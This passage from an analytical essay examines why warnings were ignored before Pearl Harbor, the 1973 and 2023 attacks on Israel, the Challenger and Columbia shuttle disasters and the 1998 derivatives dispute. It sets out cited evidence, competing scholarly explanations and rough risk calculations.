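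At Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were practising on a mobile radar after their shift ended at 7:00. At 7:02 they saw an exceptionally large echo about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where the only officer on duty was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a pilot on his second shift there. Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning. He told the operators not to worry about the echo, and the first bombs fell less than an hour later.

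The B-17s were real and arrived during the attack. But Lockard did not tell Tyler how many aircraft the echo seemed to represent, and Tyler did not ask. The flight from California had a dozen bombers, while the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft, so asking that one question might have been enough to tell them apart.

In Washington, meanwhile, Colonel Rufus Bratton of Army intelligence read an instruction to Japan's ambassador to deliver a final note at exactly 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Bratton concluded that Japan would strike an American base in the Pacific at about that time, and spent much of the morning trying to reach the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Marshall wrote a new warning, but the Army's radio link to Honolulu was down. His staff sent the message by commercial telegraph, and Short received it hours after the attack.

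### Signals, noise and missing intelligence

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic explanation of why the attack came as a surprise. Fischhoff later drew on this history in his work on hindsight. She argued that American officials had plenty of true signals of the attack, but that these lay among much more noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading evidence. Some reports pointed to Siberia and many more to South-East Asia. There had also been earlier alerts, including one in June 1940 that put the Army in Hawaii on guard against a raid for weeks, though no attack came.

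The other part is that people recognise a fact as a signal only if they already have in mind the danger it points to. Most officials thought Japan could not win a long war with the United States and so would not start one by attacking its main fleet. They expected landings in the Philippines and sabotage in Hawaii. Short therefore saw a threat of sabotage, naval readers took the harbour grid for a filing system, and Tyler assumed the approaching aircraft were friendly bombers. *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge's essay for the CIA, also examines how national stereotypes and wishful thinking influenced such readings.

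David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed about the signals. In *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor* (1991), he argued that the failure was mainly in collecting intelligence, because the United States had none that identified Pearl Harbor as a target and better analysis could not have changed that. Japan's navy kept the plan from the diplomats whose messages the Americans were reading, and the attacking fleet kept radio silence. American codebreakers could not yet read the main Japanese naval code, JN-25. According to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, they broke it only after months of further work, in time for the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

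Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares failures to prevent attacks with successes, and finds that prevention takes precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to act on it. In Dahl's view, broad strategic warnings are common but rarely enough, and calls for more imagination misdiagnose the problem.

The record supports Kahn and Dahl on the time and place of the attack. Apart from Grew's rumour, American officials had read no report before that morning that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, and nothing gave a date. The congressional committee wrote that with more imagination "someone should have concluded" that Pearl Harbor was a likely target. Several people had concluded that by March, but they still didn't know when to fly the patrols.

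Wohlstetter's account is stronger on the evidence that did exist. Her point about expectations explains why competent people made so little of the harbour grid and the radar echo. It doesn't fully explain why Washington kept the grid from the two commanders best placed to see what it meant, or why nobody checked how those commanders had responded to the war warning. Those were failures to pass information on, and would have been failures even without noise.

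As a rough calculation, suppose an officer in October 1941 put the chance of a raid on Hawaii at 5%, and thought Tokyo was four times as likely to ask for such a grid if it was planning a raid as if it was only tracking the fleet. The message would then raise his estimate to about 17%. Both figures are invented, and another officer could defend different ones. A 17% chance might not justify wearing out the patrol aircraft for two months, but it would easily justify keeping the radar on after 7 a.m. with an experienced officer at the information centre. People who argue about Pearl Harbor often treat "acting on the warning" as a single decision, although some of the available precautions were far more demanding than others.

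Some writers have claimed since 1944 that Roosevelt knew of the attack in advance and let it happen. No document shows that he did, and he would have had to read a plan that does not appear in the messages his codebreakers could decode.

### Lieutenant Siman-Tov, 1973

Unlike the Pearl Harbor record, two Israeli cases each include a single insider who saw the whole danger and pressed the point. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. On 1 October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the command facing Egypt, had written an assessment warning that a large Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real crossing of the canal. He wrote another on 3 October, listing details that did not fit an exercise. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, held both assessments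 back because they contradicted the view at headquarters. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, learned of them only after the war.

The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, called the headquarters view the "conception". CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) summarises it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The commission found that intelligence chiefs clung "stubbornly" to this belief and explained away specific warnings. The belief had once been sound, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had abandoned that condition for war in late 1972, and Israeli intelligence failed to notice.

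Egypt also worked hard to make the exercise look genuine, and kept most of its participants unaware of the planned attack. Before October, only Sadat and his war minister knew of it on the Egyptian side, the Jewish Virtual Library reports. Only 18 of 281 captured Egyptian officers had known by 4 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli listening to ordinary Egyptian units would therefore have heard men who believed they were training.

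Israel had also received warnings of war in the spring of 1973 and taken expensive precautions, but no war came. Zeira had judged war unlikely and seemed to have been proved right. ICT's *The Mossad Did Its Part* points out that the evidence had changed by the autumn. In the spring, there were few reports of preparations at the front, Egypt still lacked some of the equipment it wanted, and the Soviet Union was asking it to wait. By September, Egypt was fully equipped and reports of preparations had reached an unprecedented scale. People who remembered only that the last warning had failed missed this change.

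Headquarters would probably have disbelieved Siman-Tov's assessments even if Gedalia had passed them on, because it was already discounting better-placed sources. King Hussein of Jordan had come secretly to warn Prime Minister Golda Meir. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* reports that a naval officer named Luntz warned the commander of the navy on 30 September. In the same testimony, Zeira's nephew, also an intelligence officer, described being thrown out of a meeting for refusing to retract a dissenting view.

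A tactical warning finally changed minds. A spy told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come on 6 October "towards evening", according to the telegram in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*. Even then, at a meeting at 8:05 that morning, Zeira doubted that Sadat would attack. Meir sided with the army's chief of staff, who wanted to call up 200,000 reservists, over the defence minister, who wanted far fewer. Reservists made up three-quarters of the army's strength and needed 24 hours to mobilise, but the attack began at 1:55 p.m., less than six hours after the meeting. Although this warning was believed, it came so late that it was much less useful than a doubted warning with five days left. The commission criticised the army for having relied on a promise of ample notice.

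### The analyst in Unit 8200, 2023

Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army had obtained a Hamas plan for such a raid more than a year before and code-named it "Jericho Wall". The Gaza Division, which guarded the border, wrote at the time that it could not yet determine whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan, according to The New York Times' *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*.

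In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. Press reports call her V, or sometimes W. According to The Jerusalem Post, her evidence included the fighters reciting the verse of the Quran that headed the document. A senior officer in the Gaza Division called the scenario imaginary and proposed to "wait patiently". Colleagues took her side, and one recalled the scenario that had "seemed imaginary" in 1973.

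She tried again at the end of September, emailing several officers, including the division's head of intelligence. She warned that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper" and used the prophet Ezekiel's image of a watchman who sees the sword coming. Hanauer and Connell quote the email in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), a study for a US defence research institute. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, the head of intelligence thought a raid unlikely and decided to discuss the matter after the festival of Sukkot, which ended on the evening of 6 October.

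V's warning was strong by the criteria for credibility, because she had the access and the expertise, and colleagues could compare the exercise with the plan themselves. She reported that Hamas could carry out the raid and intended to when the order came, but she gave no date. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a decision model to Pearl Harbor, treats waiting for more information as a legitimate choice that depends partly on how fast a crisis is moving. But an exercise that rehearsed the captured plan should have settled the division's doubt, recorded in 2022, about whether Hamas had really adopted it.

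Hanauer and Connell mostly blame leaders. Politicians and generals believed that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and that its military activity was "aspirational" or for show. They ranked Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank as more urgent and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Hanauer and Connell also blame a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women, including V and the soldiers watching the border cameras, who had raised their own concerns. According to Lawfare, junior members of Unit 8200 say senior officers also ignored a report that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages.

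The two Israeli warnings failed at different points. A way to bypass Gedalia would have gotten Siman-Tov's assessments to headquarters, though they might still have been dismissed there. V didn't need one, because she had reached the responsible officer twice and had colleagues arguing on her side. After 1973, Israel had also set up a unit in Military Intelligence to challenge accepted premises. By 2023 the harder problem was disbelief, along with the priority given to other threats.

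Israel's account is still incomplete. In November 2025 the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ruled that several officers bore command responsibility. The army released the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, from service in September 2026, and the High Court allowed the press to name him shortly afterwards. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reported that Roni Numa, the retired general investigating the handling of Jericho Wall, said in July that the plans had lain "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade. He was also shocked that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

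Israel had not begun a state commission of inquiry by the third anniversary of the October 7 attack. Critics of the government told Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, that delay makes lost evidence and confused testimony more likely. New reports about warnings that reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu appeared during an election campaign (The Irish Times, *Netanyahu faces fresh scrutiny over pre-October 7th warnings*, 2026). Conspiracy theories have spread in the absence of an inquiry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7*, much as they did after Pearl Harbor.

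### The warnings nobody looks up

Reconstructing events after an attack is a good way to find where information stopped. The documents establish that the harbour grid stayed in Washington and that Siman-Tov's assessments stayed with Gedalia, and hindsight does not distort those facts. It is less certain that using the information would have changed the outcome. Hanauer and Connell think Israel could likely have prevented or contained the 2023 attack by acting on the information it had, but they made that judgement in hindsight.

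These inquiries, like others that start from a disaster, cannot show how often similar warnings were wrong. The Agranat Commission held 156 sessions and heard 90 witnesses, but its mandate covered the information that preceded one war. It had no reason to collect the assessments of other lieutenants who had interpreted other Egyptian exercises as preparations for an attack. Histories record the false submarine contacts off Oahu, the 1940 alert and the alarm of spring 1973 because a disaster followed them. V's counterparts on other desks may have written equally urgent emails about raids that never came, but no inquiry has had reason to look for them.

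## The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the US space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had argued the evening before that it was too cold to fly. They had already taken apart and measured the damaged parts from earlier flights, and no enemy was trying to deceive them, whereas Egypt had deceived Israel in 1973. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, questioned nearly everyone involved. Most of what follows comes from its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

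### The joint

The shuttle rose on two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in Utah and shipped to Florida in segments. Workers stacked the segments and sealed each joint between them, called a field joint, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. At ignition, the pressure inside the boosters bent their steel walls and slightly opened the joints. The rings had to spring out and fill the widening gap within a fraction of a second, or burning gas would escape through it.

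NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and its engineers objected to the joint before the shuttle flew. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the joint, but a 1977 test showed it opening. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them.

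In 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened. It reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and NASA waived its rule requiring a backup. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still assumed the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### How damage became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. More damage followed in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5%.

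A flight in April 1985 invalidated the calculation. The primary ring in a nozzle joint, which had a similar seal, lost 0.171 inches to erosion and never sealed. The backup held, though gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, then placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which meant the problem had to be resolved or explained before each flight. He waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger's final flight. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to propose closing old problems in its tracking system. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the request to close the seal problem while his colleagues were still looking for a fix. He told the Commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff entered the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

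The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this way of deciding "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe landing became a reason to relax the standard for the next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the pattern "normalisation of deviance", meaning the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly because it has not yet caused disaster. Laboratory studies of near misses have found a similar tendency.

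### Boisjoly's warning

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, had begun to worry about cold after a launch in January 1985. The weather in Florida had been exceptionally cold, and Thiokol calculated that the rings were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any flight until then. Boisjoly found grease between the rings that soot had turned black "just like coal". This meant that gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed, which engineers call blow-by.

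Thiokol then squeezed pieces of O-ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart at about the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, though the backup ring had well under a second to seal the joint. At 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly sent a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. He began by saying he wanted to make sure management understood how serious the erosion was. He wrote that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup sealed, and that the result could be "loss of human life". He complained that an informal team set up 12 days earlier had practically ceased to exist, and asked for an official,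 full-time one.

Lund agreed, and announced a task force on 20 August. The day before, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They called the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint "most critical", but advised that it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly's memo got a response, but a weak one. By October only eight to ten engineers were committed to the task force, and its members could not get help from other departments. One of its supporters, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint but, by his own account, did not say so to "the right people".

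In the terms used for Pearl Harbor, headquarters had strategic warning by August 1985. The tactical warning came on 27 January 1986, when Ebeling heard that the launch pad might cool to 18°F overnight and called the engineers together.

### The teleconference

The engineers reached Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood them to be recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to call Aldrich.

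The main meeting began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The engineers faxed 13 charts, some handwritten, and took turns explaining them. Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot on the cold flight had been much worse. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

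Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's manager for the boosters, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had flown 24 times without any temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch. He admitted to saying something like "when do you want me to launch, next April?", though he doubted that the people in Utah heard it. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

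Mulloy had some evidence for his position. In two tests at 30°F a full-size ring had sealed in time, although the test rig was not a real joint. He and Hardy also argued that the backup ring would stop any gas that got past the first.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers and stopped when he saw he wasn't persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and also gave up. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

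When the line reopened, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. According to the fax he signed, the temperature data were not conclusive, but colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly told the Commission that he accepted management's right to decide after hearing its engineers, and that he saw no point in doing more.

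Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing against the launch. The 53°F limit had not convinced him, but he understood that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F and could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to launch below that. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

### What the launch officials did not hear

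At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. Mulloy told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. He later explained that the O-ring issue had been resolved at his level and did not violate any launch rule. At 5 a.m. he told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised and resolved a concern about the cold. Lucas was outside the chain of command for the launch and did not pass this on.

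Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy centre all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that officials with all the facts would have launched. Both judgements were made in hindsight, and the officials had reason to say they would have waited. Even if the objection had been reported to them, they might have heard only that Thiokol had worried, reconsidered and signed a recommendation to fly, which is roughly what Lucas heard.

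When Challenger lifted off, a joint in its right booster was at about 31°F (−1°C). Smoke puffed from the joint within a second. The leak soon closed, but just under a minute into the flight a flame broke through and burned into the main fuel tank.

### The flights without damage

During the argument over temperature, managers compared the flights on which rings had suffered damage. These had launched at anything from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious trend. They left out the flights without damage, apparently because a flight on which nothing happened seemed to carry no information. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be inspected, which fall into these groups:

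| Joint temperature | Flights with damaged field-joint rings | Flights with none |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–69°F | 0 | 6 |
| 70–75°F | 3 | 5 |
| 76–81°F | 0 | 5 |

The middle column shows only the temperatures of flights that had damage. To know how often damage occurred at a given temperature, the managers needed both columns. Every flight below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. Studying warnings by collecting only disasters repeats the mistake of leaving out the cases where nothing went wrong.

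A change in the leak test does not explain the link between cold and seal damage. Before each flight, workers tested the seals by pumping air between the rings, and in early 1984 they raised the pressure. The stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and damage became much more common. All four cold flights came after this change, so a sceptic could have blamed the test instead of the cold. But among the 15 flights that had the stronger test, the Rogers Commission's flight table shows field-joint damage on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warm ones.

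A standard statistical curve fitted to the 23 flights predicts that about five of the six primary rings in the field joints would suffer some damage at 31°F, compared with about one at 60°F. A damaged ring would not necessarily destroy the shuttle, so estimating that risk also requires the probability that gas gets through the damaged ring and then past the backup. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley included these steps in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) and put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is very uncertain because the coldest previous flight was 22 degrees warmer.

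Even so, waiting for a warm afternoon would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. Under the cost-loss rule, the delay was worthwhile unless it cost more than 11% of the value of the shuttle and its crew.

### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the graphic display of data, blamed the engineers in *Visual and Statistical Thinking* for failing to show the link between cold and O-ring damage. He agreed that their theory and recommendation were right, but none of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Their focus on blow-by also invited comparison between the 53°F and 75°F flights, which both had blow-by, although only the 53°F flight also had erosion. Tufte drew a scatterplot of all the flights, with damage rising as temperature fell, and wrote that if the engineers had shown it "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger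 in such cold weather".

In a reply to Tufte, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) make three objections. First, Tufte assumed the engineers knew the temperature at every launch, when they had asked for that information and not received it. Second, he plotted an index of damage that mixed erosion with other effects, although the engineers' fear that night was blow-by. Third, his horizontal axis mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which could differ widely. At the January 1985 launch, the air was at 64°F and the rings were at 53°F.

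The first objection is the strongest defence of the people in the meeting, because they couldn't plot figures they didn't have. It is a weaker defence of NASA and Thiokol, which had been flying with damaged rings for four years. The Commission found that neither had ever analysed the flight history by temperature. It is also unclear what people saw that night. Dalal and his co-authors write that a plot of the damaged flights played an important part in the discussion, but Tufte cites a count in which only one of the 13 charts related temperature to damage, so most of the comparison was probably made aloud.

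The University of Wisconsin's *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a page of course notes, notes that Tufte's own plot bases its pattern on very few cases, and argues that a bad decision process can override good analysis. A better chart would have helped the engineers answer the objection about the 75°F flight. Whether it would have stopped the launch depends on what the managers required the engineers to prove.

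### From proving safety to proving danger

At an ordinary flight review, contractors had to show that their equipment was ready, and Marshall's managers were known for asking hard questions. Boisjoly said that on this night the engineers instead had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund had the same impression, though he recognised it only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified.

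The change in the burden of proof matters because the evidence was inconclusive. Such evidence delays a launch if the contractor must prove safety, but lets it go ahead if the engineers must prove danger. A 13% risk meets neither standard, because it is too high to call safe but the flight would probably survive. Even with Tufte's scatterplot and the later statistics, Lund could not have proved that the booster would fail.

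Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell, who thought the meeting was much like any flight review, and Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mulloy probably thought Thiokol had already met its burden when it certified the boosters on 9 January. Thiokol now wanted a new rule, and people often expect whoever proposes a change to justify it. But the cold was itself a change, and Thiokol's certification could not show that the booster was safe in conditions in which it had never flown.

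### A gamble or a habit?

One explanation is that managers knew the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. NASA had already postponed this flight, and Mulloy's remark about April suggests impatience. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly had warned in another memo in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the problem. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

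Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find that managers had broken rules under pressure. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Waivers and "acceptable risk" were formal categories that NASA used for many parts, and each decision to accept a little more erosion came with tests and signatures. Reports also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern was cut to a single page for the most senior review, and that page did not mention temperature. By January 1986, in Vaughan's account, managers sincerely believed that the joint was an acceptable risk, and they rejected an argument that did not meet their culture's numerical standard.

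Her account fits the years before the launch better than the idea that managers knowingly gambled. People hiding a known danger probably would not have briefed headquarters on every damaged ring, or imposed a launch constraint that drew attention to the problem. Gambling would also have been foolish for the managers, since losing a shuttle would delay them far longer than waiting for a warm afternoon. But Boisjoly, Thompson and Ebeling worked in the same culture and had stopped accepting the erosion by the summer of 1985, so the culture did not make the danger impossible to see.

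Pressure better explains why Thiokol reversed its position in half an hour. Mason said the caucus gave new weight to tests in which O-rings had sealed with large pieces cut out, but Thiokol had received no new evidence about cold. The new factor was a strong objection from NASA, its customer. Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol seems to be evidence against a reckless push to launch, but it also left Thiokol to choose between its engineers and NASA.

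The two sides may also have started from very different estimates of the risk. Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. To someone who believed the managers' figure, soot on a few O-rings would have seemed weak evidence of danger.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint after the accident, adding a third O-ring and heaters. The boosters flew 110 more missions, and no joint failed. NASA also set up a new safety office and changed the shuttle programme's chain of command. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another crew of seven. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board assessed how well the organisational reforms had lasted.

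The cause this time was insulating foam. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece weighing under two pounds broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris, but it had shed foam on most flights. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier missions, including one two flights earlier, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem.

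Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see what it had done. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Board traced three requests. In one, the engineer Rodney Rocha asked by email whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that someone had approached the military. She asked colleagues, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether there was an official requirement for pictures. She found none and ended the effort.

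Managers then expected those engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. The engineers could hardly do so, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. The Board recognised the same reversal of the burden of proof that had occurred in 1986. Rocha wrote an angry email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. Other safety-critical fields have built channels for people in that position.

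The refusal to photograph Columbia in orbit is hard to explain as a gamble to protect the schedule. The Board found that a space station deadline was putting pressure on the programme, and treating the foam as a serious problem could have delayed later flights. But Columbia was already in orbit, and photographing it would have taken little effort. Ham had said that nothing could be done about damage during the flight. A study for the Board later found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

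The Board concluded that the causes of the Challenger accident had not been fixed. The safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for funding and said little in important meetings. The Board also adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, but this is not independent confirmation, because she had testified before the Board and helped with its report. The unsent email and the cancelled request are evidence that doesn't depend on her theory. They show that, 17 years after Challenger, engineers again had to prove a danger before anyone would look for it.

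## The 1998 warning about derivatives

In 1998 Brooksley Born, a lawyer, chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small US regulator. She wanted to ask whether the government knew enough about a fast-growing market in private financial contracts. More powerful officials replied that she first had to show the market needed regulating, a demand much like the one NASA's engineers would face over Columbia. Ten years later those contracts played a part in the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Born became a standard example of an expert who was right and was overruled, though the documents support only part of that story.

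### How a hidden obligation spreads a loss

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a company's debt. In a swap, for instance, a firm that owes interest at a variable rate can agree with a bank to pay a fixed rate and receive the variable one. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that either will default. Others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, are private deals in which each party bears the risk that the other will default, as Born (1998) explained in *The Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, her testimony to Congress that July.

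Suppose ten banks have each lent $100 million to similar borrowers. Each bank buys protection from the same dealer, who promises to cover the whole loss if the borrowers default. The dealer has $300 million in capital. Each bank can see only its own contract, so it compares the dealer's capital with the $100 million it might claim and concludes that it is safe. If the loans become worthless, the banks claim $1 billion and the dealer can pay only 30 cents on the dollar, so each bank loses $70 million that it thought it had insured. If each has $60 million in capital, all ten fail, and their own creditors, who may never have heard of the dealer, lose $100 million in total.

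Every bank made a sensible check, and a more careful one would not have helped, because the missing information was in other parties' contracts with the dealer. A regulator that collected reports from the dealer could have seen that it had promised $1 billion with only $300 million to back those promises. A clearing house could have seen this too, and demanded a deposit, called margin, as the promises grew. Neither the regulator nor the clearing house would have improved the quality of the loans.

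### The concept release

In 1993 the CFTC had exempted most swaps from its rules, as long as the parties were institutions or very wealthy people who negotiated terms individually and did not use a clearing house. It kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. By mid-1997 the main types of swap and interest-rate option had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the total at the end of 1994. Notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, greatly exaggerates what is at stake. The CFTC put the contracts' market value at about $860 billion.

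Derivatives had also led to large losses. Orange County in California went bankrupt, and the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble was among the customers in a fraud case against an affiliate of Bankers Trust. Congress's audit office counted 360 substantial losses, 58% of which had raised concerns about how dealers sold the contracts.

In May 1998 the CFTC issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which seeks public comment before any rule is proposed. In 75 numbered questions, the agency asked, among other things, whether dealers should register, hold minimum capital, keep records or report their positions, and what they should have to tell customers. It also asked about loosening some rules, for example by permitting clearing houses for swaps. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that existing exemptions remained in force, and that any new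 restrictions would not apply to existing contracts. One of the four commissioners, Barbara Holum, dissented. She agreed that the exemptions needed review but thought the release went into kinds of regulation that might not suit this market.

Strictly speaking, this was an inquiry rather than an insider warning, because the CFTC did not predict serious harm in it. Born gave her own warnings later that year, and they became stronger as events unfolded.

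On 7 May, the day the agency published the release, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt responded in a joint statement. They expressed "grave concerns about this action and its possible consequences" (Treasury Department, 1998), questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and said they might seek legislation.

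These three already knew of Born's plans. They and Born made up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which had discussed the plans in April. Handwritten notes of that meeting appear in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. According to the notes, Rubin said the financial community was "petrified", and that if Born asked for public comments the Treasury would announce that she had no jurisdiction. Born thought he was asking her agency not to uphold the law. Nobody knows who took the notes or how closely they follow the speakers' words.

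On 5 June the three officials sent Congress a bill that would temporarily bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps. In late July, after weeks of pressure, Born's agency promised not to propose any until Congress returned the following year.

### Why the other regulators objected

Their best argument was that treating swaps as futures might void some existing contracts. US law generally required futures, which are agreements to trade something later at a set price, to trade on exchanges. The CFTC could exempt most futures from that requirement, but not those based on individual securities. If swaps were legally futures, then swaps based on shares or on a company's credit might be void, as Summers argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. Anyone who had lost money on such a swap could then have tried to avoid paying.

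It is much less clear that asking questions created this danger. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, told senators of reports that dealers were withdrawing products and that a software company had chosen Britain over the United States. Born testified that her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none. Both had an interest in what they reported. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, thought the Treasury's case was weak and wrote that by its logic "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market". Congress could also have declared existing contracts valid and let the inquiry continue.

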